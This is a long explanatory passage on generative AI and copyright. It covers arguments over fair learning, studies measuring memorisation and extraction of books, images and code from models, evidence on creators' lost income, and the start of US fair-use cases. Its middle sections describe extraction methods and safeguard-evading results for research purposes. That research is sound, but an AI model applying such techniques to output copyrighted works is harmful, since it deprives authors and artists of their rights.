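The best-known scholarly version comes from Lemley and Casey (2021), in *Fair Learning*, who think that people and machines should each be free to learn "in the way they naturally learn", which for a machine means copying the whole work. They wrote before Stable Diffusion existed, and many of their examples are systems that recognise things. A self-driving car, for instance, needs a photograph of a stop sign to learn about the sign, not the lighting. They say the question is harder when a system learns in order to make expressive work of its own. A program designed to write new songs in the style of Taylor Swift seems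 to them more like a substitute than a transformation. The fox illustrator's complaint is therefore close to the case about which Lemley and Casey are least sure.

Critics of premise 2 look for a difference between how people and models learn. Cybernetic Forests' *The Guild of St. Luke*, an essay on the history of apprenticeship, observes that human artists learn by showing work to teachers and peers, and that training has no equivalent. This is true, but it's unclear why it should matter to the illustrator, who would hardly feel better if the developer added a feedback stage. Bozenhard makes a more promising distinction, that people can answer for how they use other people's work and a model cannot. This is why we can blame a plagiarist and praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer. But the model's developers and users can answer for what they do. Bozenhard replies that responsibility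 may then be spread too widely, and admits that nobody has yet turned the idea into a workable property right.

Premise 3 is easier to attack. McIntyre suggests that freedom of thought protects human learning, and a model has no such freedom. Scale and speed matter too. Goetze notes that a person studies a limited number of works and produces new ones slowly, while a generator draws on up to billions at once. A village can let anyone fish with a rod without having to let in a trawler. A student who learns to draw foxes also owns that skill and can use it for perhaps forty years, whereas a company owns its model and can sell the same skill to millions of customers at the same time. These differences don't by themselves make training wrong, but they do mean that permission for students does not automatically extend to companies.

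Another difference is that people usually buy the books they learn from, or borrow copies a library has bought. *Unfair Learning* (2025) argues that if people had the exemption developers want, almost nobody would need to pay for a copyrighted work again. Lemley and Casey agree that charging only humans might seem unfair, and would extend fair learning to some human copying. Perault's version of fair learning covers only works accessed legally, so it does not defend the use of corpora such as Books3.

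### Facts and patterns

Lemley and Casey consider their strongest argument to be that training takes only what copyright leaves free:

1. Nobody owns facts, ideas, styles or the patterns of a language.
2. Training takes only these from a work.
3. Taking what nobody owns wrongs nobody.
4. So training wrongs nobody.

Premise 2 is not strictly true, because models sometimes reproduce works from their corpus, but this is uncommon. A bigger problem for the argument is that developers of creative models often want the qualities that make a work good, which is why they chose attractive pictures for Stable Diffusion and novels for the Pile. A supporter can answer that good composition and coherent plots are also patterns, which nobody owns. That seems right, and it is a good reply to the charge of theft.

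This reply is weaker against the other charges, because premise 3 does not hold in general. Someone who reads a stranger's diary wrongs the diarist even if they take away only facts. The illustrator, unlike the diarist, published her work, so the dispute is again about what publication permits.

### Small contributions

Defenders of training often point out how little any one work matters:

1. Removing the illustrator's drawings from the corpus would barely change the model.
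2. People whose contribution makes no noticeable difference have no claim to permission or payment.
3. So she has no claim, and nor does anyone else in the corpus.

Premise 1 is usually correct. Her 500 drawings would be about one in 4.6 million of LAION-5B's English-language pictures. But premise 2 leads to strange results. A bank clerk who takes a hundredth of a penny from each of a billion accounts gets £100,000, although no customer notices. If the developer removed every illustrator's pictures, not just hers, the model would lose much of its ability to draw. Copyhype, a copyright blog, adds that nobody questions the right of engineers, chip makers and power companies to charge AI developers. One engineer at a large company may also make very little difference to the final model, but still receives a salary.

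The collective reply supports the view that developers owe something to illustrators as a group, but it does not show that each illustrator should have a veto or how much each should receive. Some start-ups claim to measure each work's contribution to an output, though Hutiri and colleagues describe this as technically difficult. Premise 1 fails anyway when an illustrator's name is a popular prompt, because the model needs her drawings, or close imitations of them, to connect her name with her style.

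### Benefits and remedies

Some defenders of training accept that it has costs and argue that the benefits justify them:

1. Training on as much work as possible produces better tools, which benefit nearly everyone.
2. Developers could not build these tools if they had to ask permission.
3. So they may train without asking.

Lemley and Casey's examples are persuasive: cars that recognise stop signs in the rain, and scanners that identify women of colour as accurately as they identify anyone else. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) accuses AI companies of exploiting shared knowledge at "industrial scale", but also considers the case that they give something back, including new mathematics. It suggests comparing them with fertiliser companies, which sell farmers a useful product.

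Premise 2 has lost some of its force now that researchers have trained competent models on openly licensed work alone. Benefiting the public also doesn't usually entitle a producer to free materials; hospitals, for example, pay for their electricity. A developer who thinks the benefits are enormous has a reason to support public payment for training data as well as to oppose a veto.

A different argument grants that the illustrator has a complaint and opposes using copyright to answer it:

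1. Creators often do not own the copyright in their work, so stronger copyright would mostly benefit publishers, labels and studios.
2. If training required licences, only the largest technology companies could afford them.
3. A right to control learning would be hard to confine to machines.
4. So stronger copyright is the wrong remedy.

The essayist giovanh (2025) holds roughly this view in *why training ai cant be ip theft*, calling the artists' complaint legitimate but a new property right over training disastrous. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) gives the example of Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained an AI system on Westlaw's material and wanted to compete with it. Copyhype replies that this argument misdiagnoses why the AI market is concentrated, and that it would help competition by sacrificing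 authors while leaving the largest companies alone.

Premise 1 is true of many novelists and musicians, but less true of the illustrator if she kept the rights to her portfolio. Premise 3 looks the weakest, because a legislature could regulate AI training without restricting human learners. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a separate right of this kind and justifies it by the amount of information that AI systems can process. The argument is about remedies, so someone can accept all of it and still think that the developer wronged the illustrator.

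### The illustrator's case under different conditions

If the developer adds a filter that stops the generator from ever reproducing her drawings, she can no longer complain that it copies her pictures, and the argument from facts and patterns is at its strongest. But none of the four accusations depends on the output being a copy. A publisher who wants a new fox for a book cover has no use for one of her old drawings. She loses the commission because the generator can draw a new fox in her style, which the filter doesn't prevent.

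If the developer instead pays the illustrator under a licence she negotiated, knowing what users would do with her name, she has no complaint left about consent and little about disrespect. If the money arrives automatically under a scheme she could not refuse, it addresses the charge of free riding but neither of those complaints. Goetze thinks that even royalties would not make the situation just, because a generator would still take work from artists through its speed and scale. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) goes further and argues that payment can make the replacement of creators worse. An illustrator who understood and accepted the terms can hardly object to them, but illustrators who refused might, since her licence could help the generator compete with them.

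Finally, suppose the developer gives the model away. Nobody charges for her style any more, which weakens the claim of exploitation, though a company can still gain from a free product. Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion while it sought money from investors. The argument from public benefit and the comparison with learning both get stronger, because no single company controls the skill. Her objections about consent and her name stay the same, but the competition gets worse because clients can get foxes in her style for free. Even if she persuades the developer to remove her name, the copies people have already downloaded will still respond to it.

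## What a trained model keeps of the works it learned from

A downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion takes up two to four gigabytes. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI at the time, said the company had trained it on two billion pictures, which took up a hundred terabytes. The model therefore has one or two bytes for each picture, enough for one or two letters of text, so no compression method could fit every picture into it.

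A model can store much more of one work than of another, however. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta lets anyone download, has 70 billion weights and takes up more than a hundred gigabytes, while the text of a typical novel takes up about half a megabyte. Researchers have recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the model, but almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey that Meta also trained it on.

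*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann 2024) defines a work as memorised if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. Extraction is getting such a copy out on purpose, while regurgitation is the model producing one, whatever the user intended. Nobody can yet identify the weights that hold a particular passage, so researchers look for memorisation in a model's output. If a long passage comes out word for word, it must be in the model somewhere. Failing to extract a passage is much weaker evidence that it is absent, because another prompt might have worked.

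### Why models memorise some works and not others

The biggest known cause of memorization is duplication in the training data. Training once on "There are few people" makes "people" only slightly more likely to follow "There are few", but training on it thousands of times can make "people" almost certain.

Models are more likely to memorise famous passages, largely because reviewers, teachers and fans copy out the same lines, which then recur in the training data. Seven large models from several companies had memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain quotations that appear widely on the web. Phi 4's makers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but it can still complete famous quotations from them.

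Longer training has a similar effect, since every extra pass over the corpus repeats each work in it. The Pile's makers gave its books extra weight, which made those books easier to memorise. Larger models also memorise more, because their additional weights give them more room for detail. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that researchers showed in 2022 that GPT-J, which has six billion weights, had memorised at least 1 percent of its corpus.

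These causes don't explain everything. By one measure, Llama 3.1 70B has memorised about 49 percent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have memorised about 4 and 6 percent. Developers' choices about data and training presumably account for much of the difference, but few developers disclose those choices.

### Extraction probability

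To find how likely a language model is to reproduce a passage, researchers give it the text just before the passage and multiply the probabilities it assigns to the correct tokens, one after another. For a passage of 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, the calculation is:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token, p₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If each is 0.986, the model will produce the whole 50-token passage in about half of all attempts, because 0.986⁵⁰ is about 0.5. If each is 0.9, it will do so in about one attempt in 200, because 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. Small differences at each token therefore become large ones over a passage. At 0.9 per token, a 100-token passage would come out about once in 38,000 attempts.

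Even a probability of one in 200 is far too high to be luck, because ordinary prose can continue in many ways at almost every word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested this on novels published after Llama's training had ended. In one novel, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, none of roughly 62,000 passages reached a probability of one in a quadrillion. The study counted a passage as memorised only if its probability was at least one in a thousand, so it probably missed some memorised text.

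### Books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues used this measure on 200 books from Books3 and 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They chose 100 of the books at random. The rest included popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta. They took a 100-token passage from each book, used the first half as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would produce the second half. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book.

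Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but there were extreme exceptions. The table shows this for two novels. It gives the share of each book that lies in passages the model would reproduce in at least 1 percent of attempts, and the share in passages it would reproduce in at least half. Pythia is a model from EleutherAI, the group that compiled the Pile.

| Model | Book | At least 1% of attempts | At least 50% of attempts |
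|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

How much a model memorises varies widely between books, which an average would hide. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Longer prompts also recover more text. Researchers could recover about an eighth of *Beloved* from the model when they prompted it with 50 tokens of the novel, and nearly 80 percent with 800 tokens.

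These tests need about half the book as prompts, so nobody would use them to read a novel for free. A further test therefore prompted Llama 3.1 70B with only the first few words of *Harry Potter*. The model produced all 304 pages, and the result matched the original at 99.2 percent. Many of the differences were in formatting or American spelling, such as "Mom" for "Mum".

### Images

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion with the captions of pictures that appeared many times in its training data, then looked for outputs nearly identical to those pictures. They recovered some, including portraits of people and company logos. They also trained their own small models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, and recovered 1,280 of the photographs.

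*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the CIFAR-10 attack needed a training set the researchers could search and several models trained on different parts of it. Few outsiders would have either for a commercial generator. The Stable Diffusion test also focused on heavily duplicated pictures, where memorisation was most likely, so it provides little evidence about the fox illustrator's drawings, most of which probably appear online only a few times.

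### Commercial models

Companies add safeguards to the chatbots they sell, so results from open-weight models may not carry over. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models, all now old, in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. They obtained almost the whole text of two novels still under copyright from one model, but only a few percent of a book from another. Most attempts on copyrighted books yielded 10 percent or less of the text. They had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, so less of an ordinary novel could probably be recovered.

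*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that adapted versions of three leading models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 percent of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes those percentages because they include any match of five words, while researchers normally require about 37. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could appear without being copied from the book. The prompts also contained detailed plot summaries that could reveal the book's wording. The experiment generated about a hundred times as much text as each book contains, which allowed many chance matches.

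Cooper's objections seem right, and the paper includes no test on books the models could not have seen, which would have shown how many matches were due to chance. But Cooper accepts that some of the paper's longest matches, hundreds of words long, are real, and thinks commercial models may well have memorised much more than anyone has found.

### What users receive

Extraction experiments show what a determined person can get out of a model. The best evidence of what ordinary users see comes from the news publishers' lawsuit against OpenAI, in which the company had to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in them, a rate of 0.00012 percent. The publishers' own experts reported rates in the same range or lower, and Rijo reports that the longest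 passages were 29 and 43 words. In the book authors' case, OpenAI puts the rate at no more than 0.00007 percent, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026).

The result depends on what counts as a copy. In an earlier filing, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had conceded that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of the conversations might support their claim. That would be 200 to 1,200 conversations instead of 24. The publishers also dispute the sample, and in July 2026 they asked the judge to stop OpenAI from relying on it. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports their allegation that OpenAI deleted logs and concealed tools for searching them.

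The publishers' experts tried to extract articles with more than 250 million prompts, using models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users do not have. They got parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works in the case. At least for news articles, extraction was possible but unusual, even with great effort.

### Code

Copying is harder to identify in code because programs are full of routine passages that any competent programmer might write the same way. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing a model with another trained on different data. The larger of two open models trained on a collection of Python code completed 1.6 percent of its functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) almost exactly as written. The comparison model did so for 1.2 percent. Only 0.5 percent of the functions were reproduced by the first model but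 not by the comparison model, and the smaller open model's figure was as much as 50 percent lower. Without the comparison, the study would have overstated copying from this collection about threefold.

*Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) searched GitHub for the output of two code models already in use, InCoder and StarCoder, and found that both had memorised code. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) found that code models memorise less than models trained on ordinary text, and that larger ones memorise more. Neither study gives a memorisation rate for GitHub Copilot, the assistant that programmers have complained about most.

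### Copies, characters and style

All these experiments test for close matches, but creators object to much more. Suppose the illustrator often draws the same one-eared fox in a red scarf. A generator might return one of her drawings unchanged, which is verbatim copying. It might return the same fox in the same pose with slightly different lines, the visual equivalent of close paraphrase. It might draw her fox in a scene she never drew, which reuses a recognisable character. Or it might draw a badger in loose ink, which imitates only her style.

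Extraction tests reliably detect verbatim copying. The newer tests on books also allow for small changes, such as a different comma or "Mom" for "Mum". A novel reworded in every sentence would share almost no long runs of words with the original, so it would score close to zero. A court could still find that it infringes, because infringement does not require an exact copy.

There is less evidence about characters. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening of *Sandman Slim*, it did not continue with Kadrey's text, but it named the hero, James Stark, and his nickname, neither of which was in the prompt. The model had clearly learned something about the novel, though it could have done so from reviews or fan pages instead of the book. These tests are even less informative about style, because a generator can learn the look of loose ink from 500 drawings without being able to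 reproduce any of them.

### Filters and deduplication

A developer can reduce copying by removing repeated works before training, which is called deduplication. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of research on image generators, reports that attempts to extract training pictures from models such as Stable Diffusion succeed more often when the pictures were heavily duplicated, and that deduplication reduces extraction.

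Deduplication misses partial repeats. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023), Webster found that image generators still reproduced "template images" even after developers had removed duplicates from the training data. These images largely match the original but differ in some areas, so a program that compares whole pictures may not recognise them as duplicates. Similarly, deleting extra copies of a novel leaves quotations from it on thousands of other pages.

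An output filter compares what a trained model is about to show the user with an index of existing works and blocks any match. GitHub Copilot has an optional filter for suggestions that match public code. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) found that with the filter on, Copilot often produced the memorised code with slight changes instead. A stricter filter would catch more of these but also block more routine code that nobody copied.

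Output filters also do not change the model's weights. A company that runs its own chatbot can check every answer, but anyone who downloads Llama or Stable Diffusion can use it without a filter.

### Whether the model contains copies

Developers read the evidence as showing that memorisation is a rare fault. They think it should be fixed with better deduplication and filters, and that it reveals little about what a model is for. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed in the OpenAI litigation in support of neither side, argues that courts should judge training by a model's outputs under realistic conditions. The 24 conversations in 20 million are strong evidence for the developers' reading. Cooper and colleagues, who found far more memorisation than most people had expected, also doubt that many people would use a model to get a free novel, because there are easier ways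 to pirate one.

Grimmelmann and Cooper argue that a model which has memorised a work is a copy of it under copyright law. If a prompt of a few words gets a model to output another 300 pages of *Harry Potter*, those pages must already be in the weights. The artists suing Stability AI make the broader argument that its model is a compressed copy of their work. The model has only one or two bytes of weights per training picture, so it is unlikely to contain a copy of every picture, but it could contain copies of a few.

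Another objection is that a model might produce a passage only once in 200 attempts, while a music file plays the same song every time. Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) replies that the weights do not change from one attempt to the next. The variation comes from the program that picks each token, often at random. When the program uses a fixed rule, as in the *Harry Potter* experiment, the same prompt produces the same book every time.

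Critics have also compared extraction to reconstructing a picture from a scan of someone's brain, where the picture exists only after software has interpreted the scan. Lemley and Cooper answer that a separate system makes the picture from a brain scan, whereas a language model itself generates the book. This seems a good answer when the prompt is short, but it is weaker when the researcher has to supply hundreds of words to get the next few dozen.

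Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would then contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, though this test would go against Meta on *Harry Potter*. A German court has found that ChatGPT contains copies of song lyrics, while a British court found that Stable Diffusion was not a copy of the photographs it was trained on.

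Whether a model contains copies of the works it learned from matters most for open-weight models, because everyone who downloads the model would receive those copies too. Cooper and colleagues suggest a million downloads as a conservative guess for Llama 3.1 70B. They see no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly than ones that companies keep private, but think lawmakers might give less protection to developers who made choices known to increase memorisation, such as deliberately repeating particular books in training.

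## Evidence on whether generative models take work and income from creators

A model that has memorised *Harry Potter* costs J. K. Rowling a sale only if somebody reads the novel through the model instead of buying it. Proving this kind of harm would require evidence that people got all or most of a work from a model and then did not pay for it. The ChatGPT conversations disclosed in the news publishers' lawsuit suggest that this is rare, although the publishers dispute the sample.

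Creators can also lose commissions to a generator that doesn't copy anything. Evidence of this would be sales, prices or commissions falling further in markets where AI output has arrived than in similar markets where it has not. Separately, creators may lose licence fees when a developer trains on their work without permission. To prove that loss, they would have to show that the developer would otherwise have paid, perhaps by pointing to licensing deals for similar work.

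Most research is about competition from cheap new work made with AI. The quickest method is to survey creators, but their answers are hard to interpret. In a survey by the Association of Photographers, a British professional body, 58 percent said they had lost work to generative AI (PetaPixel, *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*, 2026). Only a fifth of members replied, and those who had lost work had more reason to. The same respondents reported that their income had risen 10 percent in a year. Both answers could be true, but photographers often cannot know why a client stopped hiring them.

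### Freelance writers, designers and translators

Freelance marketplaces show effects early because clients hire for one small job at a time and can stop at any time. Economists usually study these marketplaces using difference in differences. They measure how much work changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 for an exposed group, such as writers, and subtract the change for a less exposed group over the same months. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown.

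*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the work histories of about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT came out, freelancers in writing-related work got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less, relative to less exposed freelancers. Designers and artists had almost the same losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out. Freelancers with strong records did no better, and may have done worse. The average freelancer earned about $200 a month on the site, so the loss was about $10 a month. The researchers collected profiles only once, in April 2023, so they missed anyone who had already closed an account, and they couldn't see what people earned outside Upwork.

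Studies that count job advertisements find much bigger falls. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, in *Who is AI replacing?*, found that posts for writing and coding jobs fell 21 percent relative to manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. They used data on 1.4 million listings, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted postings into 116 groups of skills and found that demand for skills ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, was 20 to 50 percent below its expected trend. Jobs lasting one to three weeks fell most. Total demand on the platform still rose, because clients wanted more of the skills that ChatGPT complements or does not affect. If clients use the money they save on writers to hire chatbot developers, the gap in demand between the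 two groups grows by more than the writers lost.

There is evidence of both losses and gains for programmers. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, describes a study in which freelance translators completed fewer jobs and earned less after ChatGPT's release, while web developers completed more jobs and earned more.

The data from Hui and colleagues and from Demirci and colleagues end in 2023, before far stronger models were released. Later evidence comes from Ramp, a company that manages other firms' spending. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), written by a Ramp employee, tracks customers' payments to seven freelance marketplaces and to OpenAI and Anthropic. More than half of the firms that had paid for freelancers in spring 2022 paid for none in spring 2025. Among the firms that had relied on freelancers most, each dollar cut from freelance spending was accompanied by about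 three cents of extra spending on AI. But these firms' freelance spending had been unusually high in late 2021, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. The marketplaces also sell many services besides creative work.

### Stock images and fan art

In December 2022 a large stock-image marketplace began to accept AI-generated pictures if sellers labelled them, except pictures featuring real brands. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) used brand images as their comparison group. They collected about 3.3 million images under 1,841 search terms, 395 of them for brands. The marketplace charges the same price for every image, so competition could affect sales but not prices.

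In the newest results, from Goldberg (2026), *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, total sales rose 82 percent, while sales of pictures made without AI fell 28 percent. The number of active artists rose 47 percent, but the number working without AI fell 29 percent. Goldberg and Lam could tell whether an image had ever sold but not how often. Some artists may also have moved into brand images to escape AI, which would make the losses elsewhere look larger than they were.

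*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares illustrators with comic artists on Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art. Early generators struggled to keep a character's hair and clothes the same from panel to panel, so they suited single illustrations better than comics. In November 2022, a month after the company behind NovelAI released an image generator, AI accounted for 22 percent of new illustrations but only 4 percent of comics. In the study, illustrators who did not use AI cut their uploads by 10.1 percent relative to comic artists, and those among them who linked to commercial pages cut theirs by 14.3 percent.

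A protest against scraping could explain fewer uploads, but it would less easily explain why illustrators' posts also attracted fewer bookmarks, or why uploads fell most among artists who drew the franchises with the most AI pictures. Uploads and bookmarks do not measure income, but many Pixiv artists sell subscriptions to the followers they attract.

Cheaper pictures can also bring in customers who would never have hired an artist. Zhang et al. (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, studied a platform for commissioning art after an image generator leaked online. Prices fell, but orders rose enough that human artists' total revenue increased, mostly through simple requests from individuals. Because the artists had more orders to fill at lower prices, they did not necessarily earn more per hour. Established artists also do not always share in such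 gains. On Pixiv, fewer than 0.5 percent of them adopted AI, so most people posting AI pictures there were probably newcomers.

Artists are also moving away from what generators do well. The Pixiv illustrators most exposed to generative AI avoided the tags most common on AI pictures. Some professionals interviewed for Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* check whether AI produces the same idea they had, and start again if it does.

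### Novels on Amazon

Amazon's monthly e-book releases rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) found that books containing AI text made up more than half of 2025 releases but attracted fewer readers. Authors who had published before the boom released more books than before, and their output of books without AI held steady. The gain to readers was modest, though an earlier version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, had estimated that AI could eventually raise the value readers get from the book market by a quarter to a half.

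Creators can produce as much as before and still earn less. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtained daily sales for 14,419 self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026 and ran the full text of each through AI-detection software. Books with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI made up 20 percent of the sample and 12 percent of early sales. Their share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by mid-2026. The highest-earning author name brought in $1.7 million from eight of these books, before Amazon's commission.

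The study reports that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold. The 19-fold figure probably overstates the growth in publishing, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. The first quarter therefore has few titles, and older books accumulate afterwards even if authors publish at a constant pace. Sales in each book's first 90 days, plus any pre-orders, are a fairer test. By that measure, books with no detected AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. Their revenue rose 35 percent in the other genre, fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common.

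Dilution would produce that pattern, but other differences between genres might too. Chakrabarty and colleagues call their comparisons associational, and they have no sales data from before ChatGPT. The Authors Guild describes a steep decline in authors' earnings over the last decade, most of which came before AI could write a novel.

### Stack Overflow

Programmers answer each other's questions on the website Stack Overflow without pay, so nobody loses a fee when activity there falls, but the community can be left with fewer new answers. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) reports that weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The fall was 15.6 percent relative to four similar platforms where ChatGPT was a weaker substitute, and 25 percent in a later version of the research.

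Activity held up better on other forums than on Stack Overflow. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4 percent in help-seeking in the communities it studied. Questions on Stack Overflow are now longer and harder, according to research cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), so ChatGPT may mainly be answering the easier questions that people used to post there.

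### What readers prefer

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested whether AI can compete with skilled writers in a particular author's style. They hired 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words imitating 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Three AI models received the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts by each author. The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, by training it further on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate version for each author.

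The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages without knowing which came from AI. The writers never judged their own work. The study reports its results as odds ratios. For fine-tuned passages, the writers' odds ratio on style was 8.16, but they chose AI in 74 percent of comparisons, not eight times as often as the human passages. The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose AI. The figures for prompted models are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

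| Readers | AI method | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Prompted | 29% | 27% |
| Trained writers | Fine-tuned | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | Prompted | 51% | 57% |
| General readers | Fine-tuned | 80% | 70% |

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, while the writers would have charged about $25,000 for a novel of that length. The $81 excludes the editing needed to turn raw text into a book. A 450-word passage is little evidence of whether a model can sustain a plot, and buyers may be less interested in a book they know is AI-generated. The AI also competed with people imitating Atwood rather than with Atwood herself.

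### Whether a licensed model would do the same damage

The marketplace studies compare the market before and after generative AI. An argument against unlicensed training instead needs a comparison between today's models and models trained only on licensed or public-domain works. A judge in the authors' case against Meta listed this comparison among the issues authors would have to address.

Suppose the fox illustrator's commissions fall from 100 a year to 70. If a licensed generator would have cut them to 75, unlicensed training accounts for five of the 30 she lost. If clients would have found the licensed generator too poor to use, leaving her with 95, unlicensed training accounts for 25.

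The marketplace studies can't separate the effect of unlicensed training from the effect of generative AI in general. Goldberg told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that the stock-image results suggest AI pictures are substitutes for the human-made pictures used to train the models. AI pictures do compete with human-made ones, but the labels show only that an artist used AI, not what the generator was trained on. Shutterstock and Adobe Stock already offer generators trained on their own contributors' pictures. A model trained on licensed text might also be good enough for much routine copywriting. Stack Overflow's answers carry a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with credit, so a developer restricted to openly licensed text might still have trained on them.

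Creators reply that models compete so well only because they were trained on the disputed works, and that clients pay for styles found nowhere else. The reader experiment is the best evidence for this. Expert readers rejected imitations by models prompted with 20 excerpts but preferred those from a model fine-tuned on the author's books. The comparison is imperfect because the prompted passages came from three models and the fine-tuned ones from GPT-4o alone. The experiment also tested only imitations of particular authors, so it does not show whether an ordinary romance by a model trained on licensed work would sell. The amount an author had written made little difference, which suggests that a company could get a distinctive voice by licensing one willing novelist, though it would still need Atwood's books to imitate Atwood.

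The Amazon study offers weaker support. It looked for phrases that appear in at most five books indexed by Google and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Such phrases covered 45 percent of the text in the 50 top-earning AI books and 38 percent in the top 50 without AI. Among the AI bestsellers, books with more of these phrases earned more. This suggests that commercial AI fiction draws on wording from existing books, but the measure doesn't show which books a model learned from, and human bestsellers overlapped with earlier books almost as much.

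The Pixiv results also fit the creators' reply, since a generator trained only on licensed pictures would probably draw Pokémon badly unless the franchise's owners agreed to license them. But many Pixiv illustrators were drawing characters that belong to someone else, and a licence for Pokémon would pay the owners rather than the fan artists.

### Lost licence fees

An illustrator can lose a licence fee even if she loses no commissions, so a claim for the lost fee does not depend on how a licensed model would have affected her sales. But she has lost a fee only if the developer needed her permission, which is the point in dispute. The size of the fee is also uncertain when nobody has bought a similar licence.

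Paying creators for training data would not necessarily protect their sales. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* analyses a hypothetical platform that sells two creators' work alongside output from an AI trained on it. If the platform doesn't pay for training, it must keep the creators' work cheap enough to sell, or they will leave and take their training data with them. If it shares AI revenue with them, it can raise the price of their work until the weaker creator sells nothing, because she will stay for the training money. Both creators earn more than they would without the payments, but consumers are worse off. The AI's quality and price are the same either way, so the extra lost sales come from the payment rule. This result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data when they leave. An illustrator whose drawings have already trained Stable Diffusion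 cannot do that.

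## Fair use in the American cases over text

In the United States, a developer who copies a novel into a corpus without a licence infringes copyright unless the copying is fair use. Courts consider lost sales and licence fees mainly as evidence on that question. Judges rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, a legal-search start-up. They accepted it for training by Anthropic and Meta, though neither company won on every issue. Courts have not yet decided the question in the cases that The New York Times and other plaintiffs brought against OpenAI and Microsoft.

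### The four factors

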